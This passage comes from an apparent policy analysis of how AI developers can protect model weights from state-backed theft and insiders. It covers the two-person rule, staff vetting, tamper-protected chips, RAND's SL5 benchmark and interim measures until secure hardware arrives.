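The objection is largely right about attackers who work only over a network. They would have to break into an isolated system and then spend months or years getting the data out. An insider with physical access avoids both obstacles, and the chips now on sale offer little protection once someone can attach equipment to them.

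The two-person rule helps against insiders, but less than it may seem. Suppose a site has 50 people with the highest clearance, and a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them. If the recruitments are independent, the service has a 39% chance of recruiting at least one person and a 9% chance of recruiting at least two. Those two would also have to work the same shift, and managers can make that harder by assigning pairs at random. But 9% is high for a theft that nobody can undo. A single recruit could also distract an honest colleague for the minute it takes to attach a small device.

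Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for this, and suggest that developers may need government help. A company can interview referees and search records it can legally see, but it lacks a government's access to intelligence. Hardware altered before delivery is a similar problem. X-rays and electrical tests of incoming parts will catch some changes, but a state with years to prepare can design changes that pass these tests.

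RAND warns that investing more against one type of attack doesn't make up for gaps in defenses against another, and gives physical access and human intelligence as examples. Its SL5 benchmark includes isolated networks, supervised access for everyone and frequent device inspections. The draft standard requires the hardware features as well as the guards. A site that relies on guards alone might stop many top-priority operations, but it would meet neither the benchmark nor the standard, and it would be weakest against insiders.

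The Task Force included secure buildings in its first draft because developers need to plan them years in advance. A developer that starts construction only when it has a dangerous model will have to wait for the building as well as the chips.

### What to do while the hardware is missing

Developers that expect to need SL5 in the 2030s should give chip makers their requirements now, before the relevant designs reach tape-out. Tamper protection should come first because it has the longest wait. Thiergart and colleagues recommend writing the features into purchase contracts and testing a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Asking a year late can delay the features by about three years if the chip maker starts a new design in the meantime.

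Developers should also ask whether firmware could add accelerator-controlled isolation to a chip already in production. If it could, the early end of that range, around 2028, becomes much more likely.

A developer that will have such weights before about 2030 has to rely on interim measures. The best available combination is an isolated site with a low limit on outbound data, Blackwell GPUs in full confidential mode, and as few people and copies of the weights as possible. Confidential mode still helps in a guarded building because it keeps the weights from an administrator who has access to the software but not the hardware. This arrangement suits a model that the developer uses for its own research, but not one that has to answer the public over the internet. RAND's study, as quoted by SecurityWeek, calls protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers "currently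 not feasible."

If a single theft would be catastrophic and a state is likely to try to recruit staff, the interim measures are not good enough, and the developer should delay creating the weights until it has tamper-protected hardware. By these estimates, that could mean waiting until 2035 or later. Few companies would wait voluntarily while their competitors continue, so a delay would probably require government action or an agreement between developers.

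Nevo suggests a less drastic option, using the pilot sites as emergency storage for models that turn out after training to need protection. Moving a model there would protect it from then on, but a state could already have copied the weights during training. Developers therefore need to decide before training how much protection a model will require.
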